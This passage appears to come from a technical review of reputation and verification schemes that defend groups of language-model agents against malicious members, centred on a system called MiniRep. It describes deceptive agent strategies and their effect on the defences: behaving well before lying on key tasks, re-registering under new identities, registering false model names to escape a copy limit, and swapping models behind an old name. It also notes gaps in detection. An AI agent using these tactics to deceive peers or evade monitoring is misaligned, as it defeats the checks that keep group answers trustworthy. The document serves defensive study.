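1. It estimates the quality q of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Normally three quarters of this estimate comes from a verifier, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise right answers. The rest comes mainly from agreement among the answers, with copies of the same model counting as one source. Poor formatting lowers the result.
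2. A small neural network looks for signs of an attack, such as an instruction to ignore the other agents. MiniRep combines its output with the verifier's and flags at most 30 percent of the agents.
3. It computes each agent's weight:

weight = h × exp(3(q − median q) − 8 × risk) × penalty

Here h is the weight the agent has built up on earlier tasks. The risk is at least 0.9 for a flagged answer. For any other answer, it is a quarter of the current evidence of an attack or half of the agent's past risk record, whichever is higher. The penalty is 0.01 for a flagged answer, 0.02 for an agent with a recent record of suspicious behaviour, and 1 otherwise.

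4. It limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. Three equal copies together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one, and nine get 1.3 times.
5. It selects a pool of agents, seven out of ten in the experiments, with a preference for the highest weights and for a mix of models. It then applies the quality factor and the limit on copies again.
6. The pool takes a weighted vote. For programming tasks, MiniRep instead picks one program, partly by running the examples that come with the task.
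7. Only then does it update the records. A flagged agent is restricted for at least three tasks, and its risk record starts to shrink faster after several good answers in a row.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents correctly answer (3, −1), and three malicious agents with high reputations answer (3, 1). If votes are weighted by reputation alone, the wrong answer can win.

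Whether MiniRep prevents this depends on how far apart the records are. For an agent with steady results and no suspicious past, h is proportional to (e + 0.03)^6 × (q̄ + 0.03)^3, where e is its average rating from the verifier and q̄ its average quality. Suppose both averages are 0.7 for the malicious agents, whose present answers have a quality of 0.3 and moderate signs of an attack (0.4). The honest answers have a quality of 0.7 and few such signs (0.1). All agents run on different models, and nobody gets a flag:

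| | Each malicious agent | Each honest agent, averages of 0.5 | Each honest agent, averages of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from past tasks | 1 | 0.056 | 0.0085 |
| After the check of the current answer | 0.135 | 0.046 | 0.0070 |
| After the second quality adjustment | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.0070 |
| Total in the pool | 0.12 (three agents) | 0.18 (four agents) | 0.03 (four agents) |

The right answer wins if the honest agents' averages are 0.5 but loses if they are 0.4. Flagging a malicious agent would make the right answer win in both cases, because a flag cuts that agent's weight to less than a hundred-thousandth. But in the maths experiments the detector flagged only about 35 percent of false answers.

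### What MiniRep assumes and how it performed

Zhang and colleagues prove no theorem about MiniRep, so it has no guarantee like those for W-MSR. Most of the numbers in its formulas are fixed choices. Zhang and colleagues assume that at most three of ten agents are malicious, that identities never change, that every malicious agent answers on time and that the system knows which model each agent runs on. An agent registry could supply the model names, but an attacker who registers a false one would escape the limit on copies. The 30 percent limit on flags matches the share of attackers in the experiments, so MiniRep depends on an assumed F much as trimming does.

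The tests used 100 tasks from each of three sets: competition maths, programming and the classification of emotions in short texts. Zhang and colleagues varied the mix of models, which agents were malicious and the type of attack, for 112 combinations per set. They compared MiniRep with three simple methods, including majority vote, and four reputation systems. Among these were Beta reputation, which counts good and bad results, and EigenTrust, which comes from file-sharing networks. The table shows average scores under attack, with scores without an attack in brackets:

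| | Majority vote | Beta reputation | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, accuracy | 43.8% (59.3%) | 54.4% (55.3%) | 42.0% (56.0%) | 62.0% (66.8%) |
| Programming, tasks solved | 51.8% (79.5%) | 73.9% (76.8%) | 77.9% (76.5%) | 78.2% (77.8%) |
| Emotions, exact match | 10.7% (18.5%) | 19.6% (21.5%) | 12.4% (17.8%) | 21.2% (21.8%) |
| Emotions, partial credit | 27.9% (36.4%) | 34.9% (35.9%) | 28.5% (35.3%) | 33.9% (34.4%) |

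MiniRep's clear advantage is in maths, where it leads even without an attack. Attacks lowered its maths score by 4.8 points and Beta reputation's by only 0.9. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from checking current answers, which the other reputation systems could not do because they received the verifier's ratings only after each task. Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep without its trained checkers, so it is unclear how much the reputations add. MiniRep's lead in maths disappeared when the group contained only weak models.

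The agents did not debate in these tests, and the 112 combinations are not independent trials because they reuse the same 100 tasks. The checkers had also trained on five of the seven attack types, but MiniRep's maths accuracy was about the same on the two new types, at 61.0 and 62.4 percent.

### Earning trust in order to abuse it

An agent can behave well until its reputation is high and then lie on an important task. A reputation that changes only after the task is judged cannot prevent this. The penalty for one lie can also be small. Under Ebrahimi and colleagues' formula, with η at 0.1, a liar with a contribution of 0.3 to a wrong answer loses 3 percent of its credibility. Under Beta reputation, one bad result after 40 good ones lowers the score from 0.976 to 0.953. An agent in DRF needs at least 16 well-rated tasks to rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Lou and colleagues say an agent above 0.9 is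 exempt from further reputation checks, although their pseudocode still updates its score.

The closest experiment is one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks, in which the malicious agents worked honestly for 30 tasks and then lied on the remaining 70. In programming groups with seven strong and three weak agents, MiniRep solved 81 to 82 percent of the tasks, the best rival reputation system solved 78 to 81 percent, and majority vote solved 45 to 48 percent. In a second version, only some of the malicious agents lied on each task, selected according to their current standing in MiniRep, and MiniRep solved 79 to 83 percent.

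Neither attack tests how a system handles a single lie, because a system can let the first lie through, learn from it and still score well over the next 69. Programming is also a favourable case, since running the examples provides evidence that does not depend on any agent's reputation. The detector flagged only 9 percent of false programs in the attack types it had trained on, yet MiniRep hardly ever chose a false program. If a decision cannot be reversed, the check on the current answer has to work the first time, whatever the agent's record.

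### Returning under a new name

An agent with a ruined reputation can register again under a new identity. This is a version of the Sybil attack in which the false identities appear one after another instead of all at once. None of the four papers reports a test of it, and Zhang and colleagues rule it out by assuming permanent identities.

How much an agent gains by taking a new name depends on how the system treats newcomers. Credibility scoring and DRF start everyone at 0.5, and RAPS starts with one count for and one against each agent, which also gives 50 percent. In all three, an agent benefits from a new name as soon as its old score drops below that level. DRF even favours newcomers, because its selection rule adds a bonus for agents it has rarely chosen. After 90 selections in total, the bonus is 3.0 for an agent chosen once and 0.5 for one chosen 30 times. Reputation adds at most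 1, so it can't outweigh the newcomer's larger bonus.

MiniRep's starting values are low, at 0.18 for the verifier's rating and 0.30 for quality. A newcomer would have about 1/19,000 of the weight of an established agent with averages of 0.7. This makes a new name almost useless to an attacker at first, but it would discount an honest newcomer just as heavily, however good its answers were. A registry that charges for each identity or ties it to a known company would reduce the abuse of new names without penalising newcomers' work.

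### One score for several subjects

An honest agent may be good at one subject and poor at another. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Kimi and MiniMax ranked highest of the seven models in maths and lowest in both programming and emotions. But each set of tasks ran separately with its own records, so the experiments do not show what happens when the subjects alternate. Li and colleagues' MMLU questions mix subjects, but their agents all run on one model and differ only in assigned roles.

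If an agent is right on 90 percent of maths tasks and 40 percent of programming tasks, and does equal numbers of both, a single score settles near 65 percent. Its peers then trust it too little in maths and too much in programming. Averaging is also why a vehicle's correct reports can hide a false report about one object.

MiniRep could misclassify such an agent as an attacker, because it treats a sudden decline relative to the other agents as a risk. Suppose an agent with a good record in maths moves to programming, where its quality is 0.2 below the median. After four tasks, this rule alone would cut its weight to about 1 percent, and the agent would still have a much lower weight when it returned to maths. Separate records for each subject avoid both errors, but each record grows more slowly, and someone has to decide which subject a task belongs to.

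### A new model behind an old name

An operator can replace an agent's model without changing the agent's name, so the new model inherits a record based on the old model's behavior. No experiment in the four papers covers this case either, since each keeps its models fixed during a run.

Suppose an agent's old version got 90 of 100 tasks right and its new version gets half right. The agent's Beta score starts at 0.89 and falls to only 0.83 after 20 more tasks and 0.70 after 100. Giving old evidence less weight over time, as RAPS does, shortens this delay, but it also helps an attacker because its old lies fade from the record sooner. MiniRep's separate record of recent quality reacts faster to a decline than to an improvement, so the score takes longer to adjust when a new version is better.

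If a registry instead required a new record for every new version, an operator could discard a bad record by announcing an update.
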